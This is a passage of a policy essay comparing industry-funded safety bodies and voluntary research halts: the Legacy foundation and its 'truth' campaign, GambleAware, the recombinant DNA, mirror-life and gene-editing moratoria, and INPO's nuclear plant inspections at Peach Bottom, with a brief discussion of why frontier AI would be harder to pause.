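The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World likened itself to some anti-smoking groups funded by tobacco companies. Legg and colleagues call the comparison misleading because the law required the companies to fund those groups. One of the groups, the American Legacy Foundation, is now called Truth Initiative. In *Philip Morris announcement to spend nearly $1 billion to end smoking*, it compared Philip Morris's 2017 pledge to "fake news."

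The Legacy foundation's money came from the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998, which ended dozens of lawsuits by US states over the cost of treating smokers. The four largest American cigarette makers signed it with 46 states (US Tobacco Atlas, *The Master Settlement Agreement, 1998*). The settlement required the companies to pay the foundation $25 million a year for ten years. They also owed $250 million in 1999 and $300 million in each of the next four years for a public education fund (settlement text, Idaho Attorney General, 2018). These payments total $1.7 billion before adjustments for inflation and cigarette sales.

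The companies had no say in who ran the foundation. Associations of state attorneys general, governors and legislators each chose two directors from among their members, and those six chose five more, most of them with expertise in health or child psychology.

But the large payments lasted only five years. From 2004 the companies would owe another $300 million a year only if the manufacturers in the settlement had held at least 99.05% of the US cigarette market the year before. If smokers switched to small brands outside the settlement, the foundation would lose its main income. It therefore had a financial interest in the market share of the companies it criticized. The education payments ended in 2003, according to Chief Marketer's *'Truth' Campaign Wins Court Appeal*, and the foundation had to look for other money.

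The settlement also barred the foundation from lobbying or taking sides on candidates or ballot measures. The foundation could use the education fund only to inform people about the addictiveness, health effects and social costs of tobacco, and not for any "personal attack on, or vilification of," a person or company.

The companies wanted this clause because of an earlier campaign in Florida, also called "truth." One of its television ads, "Demon Awards," parodied the Oscars, with tobacco winning the prize for most deaths in a year over murder, suicide and illegal drugs. Hitler, Stalin and tobacco executives applauded from the audience. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Influence Tobacco Control Media* (National Cancer Institute, 2020) lists negotiated settlement restrictions among the industry's strategies for weakening anti-smoking campaigns.

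### Lorillard and the dog walker

The clause affected the foundation's ads before anyone went to court. The 2005 court opinion in *American Legacy Foundation v. Lorillard Tobacco Company* (FindLaw) says the foundation hired a law firm to review every draft. The lawyers rated an ad high-risk if they saw a one-in-three chance that it broke the settlement, and low-risk if the chance was one in ten. The foundation abandoned several high-risk ads and softened others. One script accused the tobacco industry of killing a third of its customers, and the final version blamed tobacco products instead. In another ad, teenagers brought a giant shredder to a tobacco company's headquarters and offered to destroy documents, which the draft called "incriminating" and the revised version called "embarrassing".

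In July 2001, Lorillard, the oldest US tobacco company, objected to one of the foundation's radio ads. In the ad, a dog walker phones Lorillard's office and offers to sell it dog urine, because urine contains urea, which is also in cigarettes. Lorillard first threatened to sue for defamation, then for breach of the settlement. After a spokesman suggested the company might sue in 46 states, the foundation sued first, in Delaware in February 2002, asking the court to declare its ads lawful.

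The case depended on the meaning of "vilification." Lorillard argued that the word covered anything that tends to lower someone's standing, which would have ruled out most criticism. The foundation argued that it covered only extreme, untrue attacks. The two sides chose 20 ads for the court to assess, and Lorillard conceded that the judge could treat them all as true.

In August 2005 Judge Stephen Lamb ruled for the foundation. He found that courts had mostly used the word for something much stronger than disparagement, such as racial abuse or accusations of sexual crimes. "These are not scurrilous and vitriolic attacks," he wrote of the ads, as quoted by SHOOTonline. NPR Illinois (2005) reported that he thought a couple of them came close to the line. Delaware's Supreme Court agreed with him in 2006 and held that a personal attack must target a specific individual, according to Tobacco Control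 Laws.

The foundation kept its money and its style of advertising, but it had spent more than four years in litigation. Chief Marketer reported that the case and the loss of funding had both hampered the campaign. The large payments had ended by the time the foundation knew what it was allowed to say.

### Did the "truth" campaign reduce smoking?

The foundation's national campaign began in February 2000, and smoking among American teenagers fell quickly over the next two years. Smoking had already been falling, so it was unclear how much the campaign contributed. Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005) estimated this in *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between 'truth' antismoking ads and youth smoking*.

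The researchers used a national survey that each spring asks roughly 50,000 students in grades 8, 10 and 12 whether they have smoked in the past 30 days. For each of the country's 210 television markets, they added up the campaign's advertising since it began, measured in gross rating points. These are the percentage of the audience an ad reaches multiplied by the number of times it reaches them, so an ad that reaches half of all teenagers four times scores 200. If the campaign worked, smoking should have fallen more in markets with more advertising. Students surveyed before 2000, when none of the ads had aired, served as a comparison.

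Smoking fell further in markets with more advertising. The study controlled for cigarette prices, state spending on tobacco control, local income and education, and students' own backgrounds. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews such programs, the campaign had little effect by spring 2000, a few months after it started, but a clear effect by 2001.

Between 1999 and 2002, the share of students who smoked fell 7.3 percentage points, from 25.3% to 18.0%. The model predicted that without the campaign, 19.6% would have smoked in 2002. The difference of 1.6 points is about 22% of the drop, or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers.

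The study's main weakness is that the researchers could not assign the advertising at random. Places with more advertising may also have had stricter local laws or better school programs, and the campaign's estimated effect would then include theirs. The study also measured how much advertising a market received, not what each student saw. It wasn't independent of the foundation, whose president, Cheryl Healton, co-wrote it. The 22% is best taken as a plausible estimate, and it means that more than three-quarters of the decline had other causes.

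Later studies had mixed results. Farrelly and other colleagues followed 8,904 people who were 12 to 17 years old in 1997, and estimated in 2009 that the campaign had prevented about 456,000 young people nationwide from starting to smoke by 2004. But researchers who used the school survey to follow 18-year-olds for one or two years found no sign that those more exposed to anti-smoking campaigns were less likely to start.

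The tobacco industry ran its own youth campaign in the same period, with the slogan "Think. Don't Smoke." *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) compared the two campaigns by surveying the same young people more than once. Those who remembered the "truth" ads were less likely to start smoking and held stronger anti-smoking beliefs. Those who remembered the industry's ads were more likely to say they intended to smoke soon, although they were no more likely to start. The comparison probably makes "truth" look somewhat better than it was, because teenagers who already dislike smoking may remember anti-smoking ads better and one of the researchers worked for the Legacy foundation.

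Compulsory payments by companies don't guarantee steady funding for a program. Florida had its own settlement with the tobacco industry, but it ended its original anti-smoking campaign. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) used surveys of about 1,800 young people each and found that smoking was still falling in 2004 but had risen significantly by 2006 among those aged 16 and over.

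### GambleAware and the gambling levy

GambleAware began in 2002 and became the main British charity paying for research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm. Gambling companies funded it with voluntary donations. Its history is largely a series of attempts to stop donors from influencing how it spent their money.

The first solution was to have one body raise the money and another distribute it. The government and others involved concluded in 2011 that this was not working, and the two bodies merged the next year. By November 2012, half of the merged charity's trustees had links to the industry. The charity appointed an independent chair in 2016, and by 2018 no trustees came from the industry, according to GambleAware's (2026) account of its own history.

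The doubts continued after the board changed. In 2022 NHS England, which runs the country's public health service, stopped taking GambleAware's money for NHS gambling clinics because patients and doctors were uneasy about its source. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities, later looked into GambleAware's independence. It closed the case without criticism and, according to GambleAware, was "assured that the trustees have taken appropriate steps" to protect that independence. Because the regulator was judging the trustees' conduct, it could not settle whether patients should have to accept help that gambling companies had paid for.

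GambleAware said it had long called for a compulsory levy on the industry. The government introduced one in 2025, under which most licensed operators pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of their gross gambling yield, the money they keep after paying out winnings. Vixio's *GambleAware's Demise Stokes Fears Over Future Of UK Research, Treatment* (2025) reported that most of the industry's voluntary funding then went to the government.

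The government gave GambleAware's work to three new commissioners, one each for research, prevention and treatment. In July 2025 the charity announced that it would close (GambleAware, 2025), and it closed on March 31, 2026. Its leaders wrote in the Big Issue that "no charity, however effective, can replace a statutory system."

GambleAware campaigned for the levy that put it out of business, which would be good evidence of sincerity if it had expected to close. But it was already distributing the industry's money and may have expected to distribute the levy too. Its willingness to close in an orderly way is more convincing. In its last financial year it paid out £8.3 million to keep services stable during the change.

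The day before GambleAware closed, its chief executive, Anna Hargrave, wrote to a parliamentary committee about the new system. She warned that funding decisions were late, that nobody was coordinating treatment, and that people with experience of gambling harm had no voice (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from Anna Hargrave, Chief Executive, GambleAware*, 2026). She also pointed to gaps in the rules on advertising and online safety. SBC News (2026), which covers the industry, raised the concern that the charity was closing just as money troubles at home could increase demand for its services. Vixio reported a fear that research under government control would become political.

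### "When the Fun Stops, Stop"

Britain's best-known warning about gambling, "When the Fun Stops, Stop," came from the Senet Group, an industry body, and not from GambleAware. The study *When the Fun Stops, Stop* points out that the campaign presents gambling as normally enjoyable, and that the Senet Group said at different times that the message was to pause, to calm down or to give up for the day.

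Newall and colleagues tested the slogan in 2022 in three randomized online experiments with gamblers in Britain. Participants could bet real money in a setting designed to resemble a gambling website, and only some saw the slogan. *What is known about population level programs designed to address gambling-related harm* reports the results.

In the first experiment, 506 participants could bet on football matches. Those who saw the slogan placed 41.3% of the bets available to them, and those who did not placed 37.8%. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.15). The 95% confidence interval for the odds of betting ran from 7% lower with the slogan to 61% higher, so the results are consistent with a small reduction in betting but not a large one.

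The second experiment used a virtual roulette wheel and tested two versions of the slogan against no message. About 500 people saw each version. Those who saw the yellow version bet 3.6 percentage points more of their available money than those who saw no message, but the interval for that estimate began at zero. The black-and-white version made no detectable difference. A third experiment used football again, with 502 people in the slogan group, and also found no effect.

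None of the experiments found that the slogan reduced betting. They measured betting only in the short term, so the slogan could still change attitudes slowly over years. But any such change is unlikely to be large. *Designing Improved Safer Gambling Messages for Race and Sports Betting* cites several studies in which gamblers mostly ignored general slogans like this one, particularly on signs in gambling venues.

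### Compulsory payment, mandate and leadership

Compulsory payment made the clearest difference to budgets. Philip Morris cut its yearly payment to the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World by 78% between 2019 and 2022, despite a 12-year funding pledge. Lorillard objected to the dog-walker ad but could not punish the Legacy foundation by paying less. It had to go to court instead, and it lost. But the cigarette makers had already used their influence when they negotiated the settlement. They agreed to make large payments in exchange for limits on how long the payments would last and what the foundation could do with the money.

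What these organizations said depended more on their mandates than on whether the industry was forced to fund them. The Legacy foundation's task was to stop teenagers from smoking, which would deprive cigarette makers of future customers. The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World had a contract to study a kind of product that Philip Morris wanted to sell. If a court had forced the company to pay for the same contract, the grantees would probably have reached similar conclusions, but with less worry about losing their grants.

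Leadership also mattered, but its effect is hard to separate from the effect of who made the appointments. Chuck Wolfe, the Legacy foundation's first employee, had directed Florida's "truth" campaign, and he hired its advertising agency for Legacy. The directors he worked for owed their seats to state officials. Yach worked with Philip Morris to set up his foundation and then picked its board himself. GambleAware removed its donors' representatives from its board of trustees while still taking the donors' money. This arrangement satisfied the Charity Commission but not NHS England.

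The three charities work in two countries and have different products and tasks, so comparing them cannot show how much each cause contributed. Britain's new levy might have been a better test, because the country and the problem stayed the same. But the government also replaced the people who distribute the money, so later improvements or failures could be due to either change. A randomized experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence that it matters who pays.

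The Legacy foundation had secure funding but still could not argue for a halt. The settlement's ban on political activity covered all of the foundation's money, including the $25 million a year that the companies had to pay even if they disliked its ads. The foundation could tell teenagers that cigarettes would kill them, but it could not support a ballot measure to tax cigarettes or ban their sale.

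## Biologists who called a halt to their own research

Tobacco and gambling companies paid others to work against the harm their products did. Three groups in biology have gone further and called for a halt to work in their own field, though they gave up very different amounts. In 1974 molecular biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. In 2024 a group that included researchers who had hoped to build "mirror" bacteria said that nobody should build them. In 2025 three cell and gene therapy organizations called for a ten-year moratorium on editing genes that children would inherit.

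### The Berg letter

By 1973 biologists could join a piece of DNA from one organism to DNA from another, producing *recombinant DNA*. They often inserted the piece into a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another, and grew it in the bacterium *E. coli*. Because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, a dangerous gene might spread from laboratory bacteria to people or to other microbes. Scientists at a conference in 1973 asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the problem.

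Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, led the response. He had already given up his own experiment with a tumor virus. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he was "really shocked" two years later to find other scientists requesting plasmids for the same type of work. He met with a small group of colleagues in April 1974, and their appeal appeared in *Science* on July 26.

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Scientists could still put other animal DNA into bacteria, but the letter urged them to weigh such plans carefully. It also asked the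 director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines.

Eleven scientists signed the letter. At least four of them, Herbert Boyer, Stanley Cohen, Ronald Davis and David Hogness, had done recombinant DNA experiments that it cited, so they were asking themselves as well as their rivals to hold back. Some of their work was still allowed, including putting fruit fly DNA into bacteria, which the letter listed among recent experiments. The signers admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

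Many scientists protested the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed." No law required anyone to obey it. It lasted about seven months, until the international meeting that the letter had proposed.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 scientists and several lawyers met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that participants had agreed to let most of the work go ahead behind barriers whose strength matched the estimated risk. The rules would be strictest at the beginning.

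| Risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from harmless bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes inside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
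| High | Making a very dangerous human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

Participants put the most faith in biological barriers. They planned to use bacteria too delicate to survive outside the laboratory, carrying plasmids that could not move to other hosts. They expected such organisms to make the experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude."

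The conference relaxed the halt but extended the rules to more experiments. Experiments with animal viruses could resume under moderate containment. Experiments with DNA from mammals and birds, which the 1974 letter had only asked scientists to consider carefully, now needed moderate containment too, because the DNA might contain unknown viruses. Scientists were still not to clone DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, clone toxin genes, or grow more than ten liters of bacteria that could make harmful products.

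In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines that sorted experiments by risk and tied them to standard laboratory safety levels. This made the scientists' promise to one another a condition of NIH funding.

Critics argue that the scientists defined the problem narrowly to keep control of it. All five members of the organizing committee were biological researchers. Their summary statement discusses microbes escaping from laboratories but not biological weapons or the alteration of human genes. The historian Luis Campos, whom Ornes (2026) interviewed for *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human." He says that technical discussion crowded out the question of whom the technology would affect, and that participants began drawing up guidelines only after the lawyers mentioned liability. Fear of lawsuits may therefore have motivated the rules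 as much as conscience did.

The halt held, as defenders of Asilomar say, but scientists had less evidence for lifting it than those defenders suggest. The summary statement acknowledges that scientists knew little about how long laboratory bacteria survive outdoors, and even less about whether recombinant DNA would help them do so. The main new development was a promising way to contain the bacteria, using weakened strains that were still being prepared. This satisfied the Berg letter, which had asked for a halt until scientists either understood the hazards better or could prevent the organisms from spreading. The scientists resumed work because they expected containment to succeed, and left much of the research on the danger itself for later.

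### Researchers who had wanted to make mirror cells

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. All known life builds DNA from right-handed units and proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror cell would reverse every such molecule. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

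A mirror bacterium could be dangerous because living things recognize and attack microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. If one entered the body through a cut, the immune system might not detect it while it multiplied. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not eat it. It could still live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought mirror antibiotics or resistant crops could protect only some potential victims. Scientists could design a strain to depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but someone else could remove that safeguard fairly easily.

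Five years earlier, several of the same people had been eager to begin the research. In February 2019 some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met near Washington to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass, who builds synthetic cells, told Ornes. That year the foundation awarded $3 million for work to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells," according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Kate Adamala, one of the recipients, was later first author on the warning in *Science*.

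No immunologist attended the 2019 meeting. Chemists at Purdue University had briefly pointed out the danger in the 1990s, after another team made the first mirror protein, but mirror cells then seemed too remote to worry about. Each specialist saw only part of the danger, because biologists did not know how large chemists' mirror molecules had become, and chemists were unaware of biologists' progress in building cells from scratch.

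The investigation began with a funder outside the field, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which had been studying catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study several such risks, including mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt described his worries to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, who could not find one either.

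Through late 2023 and early 2024, a growing group that included Adamala asked experts to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Relman visited Glass with James Wagstaff, a structural biologist from Open Philanthropy. At first Glass thought the danger could not be real. As they went through the arguments, he began to feel ill as he realized that two decades of his own work might help cause a catastrophe.

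Thirty-eight scientists signed the December 2024 article, which came with a 299-page technical report. They thought mirror life was probably at least a decade away. They wanted no one to do research aimed at making mirror bacteria, and asked funders not to pay for it, unless compelling evidence showed that mirror life was safe. They also recommended preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or enough mirror proteins to build a cell. They proposed no new limits on making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs because the body struggles to break them down.

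A team of researchers later stated in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. This is encouraging but less impressive than it may seem, because the work had barely started.

### The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund

Some of the scientists helped found the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that supports research into the risks and tries to get rules in place before anyone can make mirror life. Wagstaff left Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2024 to set up and lead the fund, and returned in January 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *James Wagstaff*. James Smith, who also signed the *Science* article, now runs the fund. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Founders Pledge.

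Much of its work is bringing people together. It requested and sponsored a US National Academies workshop on mirror biology. It also supported a meeting run by Arizona State University and the University of Nevada, Reno, which drew more than 125 people, according to *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). In the first half of 2026, it supported discussions at a meeting of American immunologists, a forum of national ethics councils and a health security conference in Kuala Lumpur, it reported in *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026).

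The fund also staffs a working group at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, that is writing recommendations for governments. Carnegie's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* lists four co-chairs, two of whom, Wilmot James and Chenli Liu, signed the 2024 warning.

No company that hopes to sell mirror products pays for the fund, so none can punish it by withholding money. The fund instead leans toward warning of danger. One of its main funders had paid for the early investigation of the danger, and its first director came from that funder's staff. Its warnings therefore add little evidence of danger, as with any advocate whose leaning is known. The better evidence is that researchers such as Adamala and Glass, who had wanted the project to succeed, looked for a flaw in the argument and did not find one.

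### The dispute over mirror ribosomes

Some scientists doubt the danger or think it is distant. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science." Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, puts them at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, although he wants more study. Other skeptics point out that certain sugars already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, even in disease-causing microbes, and that the immune system can recognize both.

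The signers of the warning suggested some experiments with separate mirror molecules, which could test part of the argument without creating a cell. But such experiments cannot fully show how a whole mirror bacterium would behave in a body or a forest, and if the signers are right, testing one to settle the question would be too dangerous.

The hardest practical disagreement is over mirror ribosomes, the mirror-image versions of the parts of a cell that make proteins. Adamala would stop before anyone builds one, because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror cell would then be fairly straightforward. Zhu thinks a mirror ribosome would still be far from a mirror cell, and wants mirror ribosomes because they might make medically useful proteins more efficiently than chemists can.

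Zhu's laboratory has a stake in the answer, but Zhu also knows the chemistry well. Each side's case depends on how hard it would be to get from a ribosome to a living cell, and nobody has tried. Because a mistake could be irreversible and the benefit is mostly cheaper production, Adamala's line seems more sensible for now. Working scientists would also have to give up more under it than under the original warning.

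### Policy on mirror life

By the spring of 2026, UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, had recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The Sloan Foundation and other large charities had said they would not fund research leading to such cells. In March 2026 the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers published a brief on the risks, and the World Health Organization later issued an explainer.

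The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association said jointly that mirror organisms "should never be created." The British government promised to work toward identifying and reducing the risks. The Carnegie Endowment and the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund organized a summit in Singapore for September 2026. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* describes the summit as the best near-term chance of an agreement to prohibit the mirror ribosome.

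These steps are recommendations, promises and grant decisions, and none of them makes it a crime to build a mirror cell. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) was still explaining the basic science to officials who might be new to the subject. It estimated that scientists might be able to make mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

### The moratorium on heritable gene editing

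Gene therapy companies mostly try to change *somatic* cells, such as blood cells, which patients do not pass on to their children. Heritable editing changes embryos, eggs or sperm, so later generations inherit the changes, including any mistakes. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls he had edited as embryos.

On May 27, 2025, three organizations called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. Two were scientific societies, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy. The third, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, is an advocacy group with more than 400 members, including biotechnology companies, universities and patient organizations. The Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) said that nobody could yet make the procedure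 safe, that patients had no compelling need for it, and that society had not agreed on whether to allow it. The three organizations wanted stronger legal bans, limits on access to equipment and materials, and no academic or financial rewards for researchers who went ahead.

Most of the alliance's members would give up very little under the moratorium. The announcement noted that the United States, Europe and much of the rest of the world already banned heritable editing. It praised somatic therapies, which many of the members develop, and asked for no new limits on them. The head of the American society cited those therapies as a reason not to pursue heritable editing.

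The members also had an interest in protecting ordinary gene therapy, because a scandal over edited babies could frighten away patients, regulators and investors. In November 2025, after news reports about companies that wanted to edit embryos, the three organizations warned that such ventures "risk undermining public trust in the entire field of genetic medicine" (ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025)). Calling for a ban could reduce that risk, and it required little sacrifice from the members because the product was someone else's.

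Their technical argument may still be correct. They point out that editing may change only some of an embryo's cells, or change the wrong part of its DNA. They want years of data on several generations of monkeys or other primates before anyone considers human use. ISCT listed a June 2026 news report that a newer method of editing human embryos fixed some mutations but created others. Two months later, *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) repeated the call for a moratorium. Tim Hunt was the alliance's chief executive when it made the original call.

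### What the callers gave up

| Call | What the callers stopped or gave up | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Experiments they could have done at once, for about seven months, followed by the expense of containment | Most other work with recombinant DNA |
| Mirror life, 2024 | For a few of them, a long-term goal and the grants that went with it | Mirror molecules and most work on synthetic cells |
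| Heritable gene editing, 2025 | A possible future market, already illegal in many countries | Their whole existing business in somatic therapies |

The 1974 signers made the clearest immediate sacrifice by holding back from experiments that were ready to run, in a fast-moving field where someone else might have made the discovery first. That sacrifice was evidence of their concern, though it was brief. Berg's earlier decision is stronger evidence of personal worry, because he dropped his own experiment before asking anyone else to stop.

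Adamala and others who had worked toward mirror cells gave up a more distant goal, apparently for good. Signers who had never planned to build one gave up much less. Some had a commercial interest in research that the warning exempted. Sebastian Oehm, for example, co-founded SynX Therapeutics, a company that explores mirror proteins, according to BBC Science Focus. His interest doesn't make the exemption wrong, since a single protein cannot reproduce, but his signature is weaker evidence of what he would sacrifice.

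### Why AI would be harder to halt

All three groups called for a stop before anyone had built a large business on the work. In 1975 the Asilomar participants noted that recombinant DNA had no practical application yet. Mirror cells do not exist, and heritable editing has no legal market in many countries. Frontier AI companies, which train some of the most capable AI models, already sell those models. Pausing work on better ones would put their income and their investors' money at risk.

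Researchers could also get much of the benefit in other ways. They once thought mirror cells might mass-produce mirror molecules for drugs, but advances in chemistry have made the cells unnecessary for that, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). Patients with genetic diseases can hope for somatic therapies. AI companies have no equally good substitute for more capable models, because they compete on capability. Existing models and specialized systems could still provide some of the benefits during a pause.

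Frontier AI does resemble these cases in one helpful way, since few organizations can do the work. Training the most capable models takes more money and computing power than most companies have. Mirror life might cost $500 million to $1 billion to create, according to estimates cited by 80,000 Hours. A biologist would probably have to get that money from governments or foundations, which can refuse, whereas AI companies get theirs from customers and investors, who mostly want the work to continue.

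Advances in AI may also shorten the time left to act on mirror life. Founders Pledge wants mirror ribosomes banned before AI speeds up synthetic biology enough for someone to build one.

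## Inspectors inside nuclear plants and banks

Unlike the biologists who called for a halt to research they knew firsthand, an inspector has to learn about other people's work, and can learn more by visiting often or staying on site. But an inspector who spends years with the same people may come to trust them too much, or depend on them for income, and then hesitate to recommend a halt. American nuclear plants and banks have relied on close inspection for decades.

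### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident made the industry doubt its programs for choosing, training and testing operators, according to an early account published by the National Academies. By the end of the year, the companies that ran reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A panel appointed by President Carter had recommended such a body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

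The companies pay for INPO, and no law created it. It cannot order a reactor to stop, a power that belongs to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who works at INPO, described the organization's mission as promoting "excellence in safety and reliability." Owners already want reliability because a reactor earns money only while it runs, so they can accept this mission more easily than one to argue for shutdowns.

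INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other plants. The team watches people work, writes up what falls short, and notes which problems have come back since the last visit. It then presents its findings to the company's top executives at an "exit meeting." INPO also gives the plant an overall rating, with 5 the worst. Plants with poor ratings get extra visits.

The reports are confidential, but chief executives and insurers see some of INPO's findings. Every year, INPO shows the industry's chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures nuclear plants, would cover one utility only if INPO sent the insurer every evaluation. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly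 impossible to get insurance.

### Peach Bottom

This system faced a hard test at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The fullest account is a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote in January 1988 to the board of the plant's owner, which forwarded it to the NRC (Philadelphia Electric Company, 1988). Pate had INPO's reputation to defend, but he attached documents from the time.

In December 1984, INPO's evaluators found that performance was declining. They told the company's two top executives that managers showed "a pervasive unwillingness" to confront poor work. INPO returned a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low." In April 1986 he met both executives privately after operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate a reactor's power. INPO evaluated the plant again that October, saw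 some improvement, and raised the rating to 4.

The NRC was making similar complaints. In June 1986 it criticized management's lack of involvement and fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors, which it linked to complacency among the staff. In November the NRC's chairman met privately with the chief executive.

Pate's list of these warnings includes none about operators sleeping on duty. Six engineers from General Electric reported that. The utility had hired them in late 1986 to make the operators more professional by working alongside them on each shift, and the operators resented them. The engineers first told the utility's managers what they had seen, and when nothing changed they went to the NRC.

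The NRC's regional office received the information on March 24, 1987, according to the agency's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Stello's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988) reports that investigators quickly confirmed that operators had slept on duty and had sometimes left the control room area unattended. On March 31 the NRC ordered the company to shut down the plant's one operating reactor within 36 hours. The other was already off for refueling. Plant and corporate managers had failed to find and correct the problem, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988).

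After the shutdown, INPO formed a five-person industry panel, at the chief executive's request, to help with the recovery. In August the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. Pate told a committee of the company's board that the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that the improvements would not last because corporate management had not changed. In September the company told the NRC's commissioners that the trouble lay mainly at the plant, but they did not accept this either. INPO evaluated the plant again that month and put its rating back to 5.

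INPO still depended on the company for access. In December executives refused to let INPO see their internal investigation, but they gave way after Pate telephoned and insisted that INPO had "an inherent right to know the relevant facts." The file contained reports that everyone in the control room had once been asleep, and that operators had played video games and held rubber band fights there. The company had told INPO that the situation was less serious than these reports indicated.

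In his January letter, Pate blamed the corporate office. He separately asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the head of the NRC. The company sent the letter to the NRC on January 29 but did not give the agency a full response to the shutdown order until April 1988, after what the NRC called "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations."

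That August the NRC issued a $1.25 million penalty and notices to individual operators, according to its *Order and Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (1988). The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported that the fine was the largest in the agency's history. The NRC voted in April 1989 to let the plant restart. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the agency's staff believed the company had dealt with the "root causes."

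INPO had therefore identified the management problem more than two years before the shutdown, but its private warnings did not fix it. Pate's chronology records no request from INPO to stop the reactors, even when INPO gave the plant its worst rating. The General Electric engineers were even closer to the plant's operations because they worked every shift, and they could go to a regulator with the power to act.

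Pate, however, thought the company's restart plans contained too many independent monitors, who would weaken the managers responsible for the plant. He also wrote that the operators had probably behaved worse because they resented the engineers. He may have been right about the resentment, but without those engineers, the NRC might have gone months without learning about the sleeping.

### Why plant owners police one another

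*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) explains why nuclear companies wanted strict inspectors even though the industry paid them. After Three Mile Island, the companies' leaders believed that a disaster at any plant would seriously damage the whole industry, so each company's future depended on its least safe competitor. Rees calls the resulting system "communitarian regulation" and argues that it worked remarkably well.

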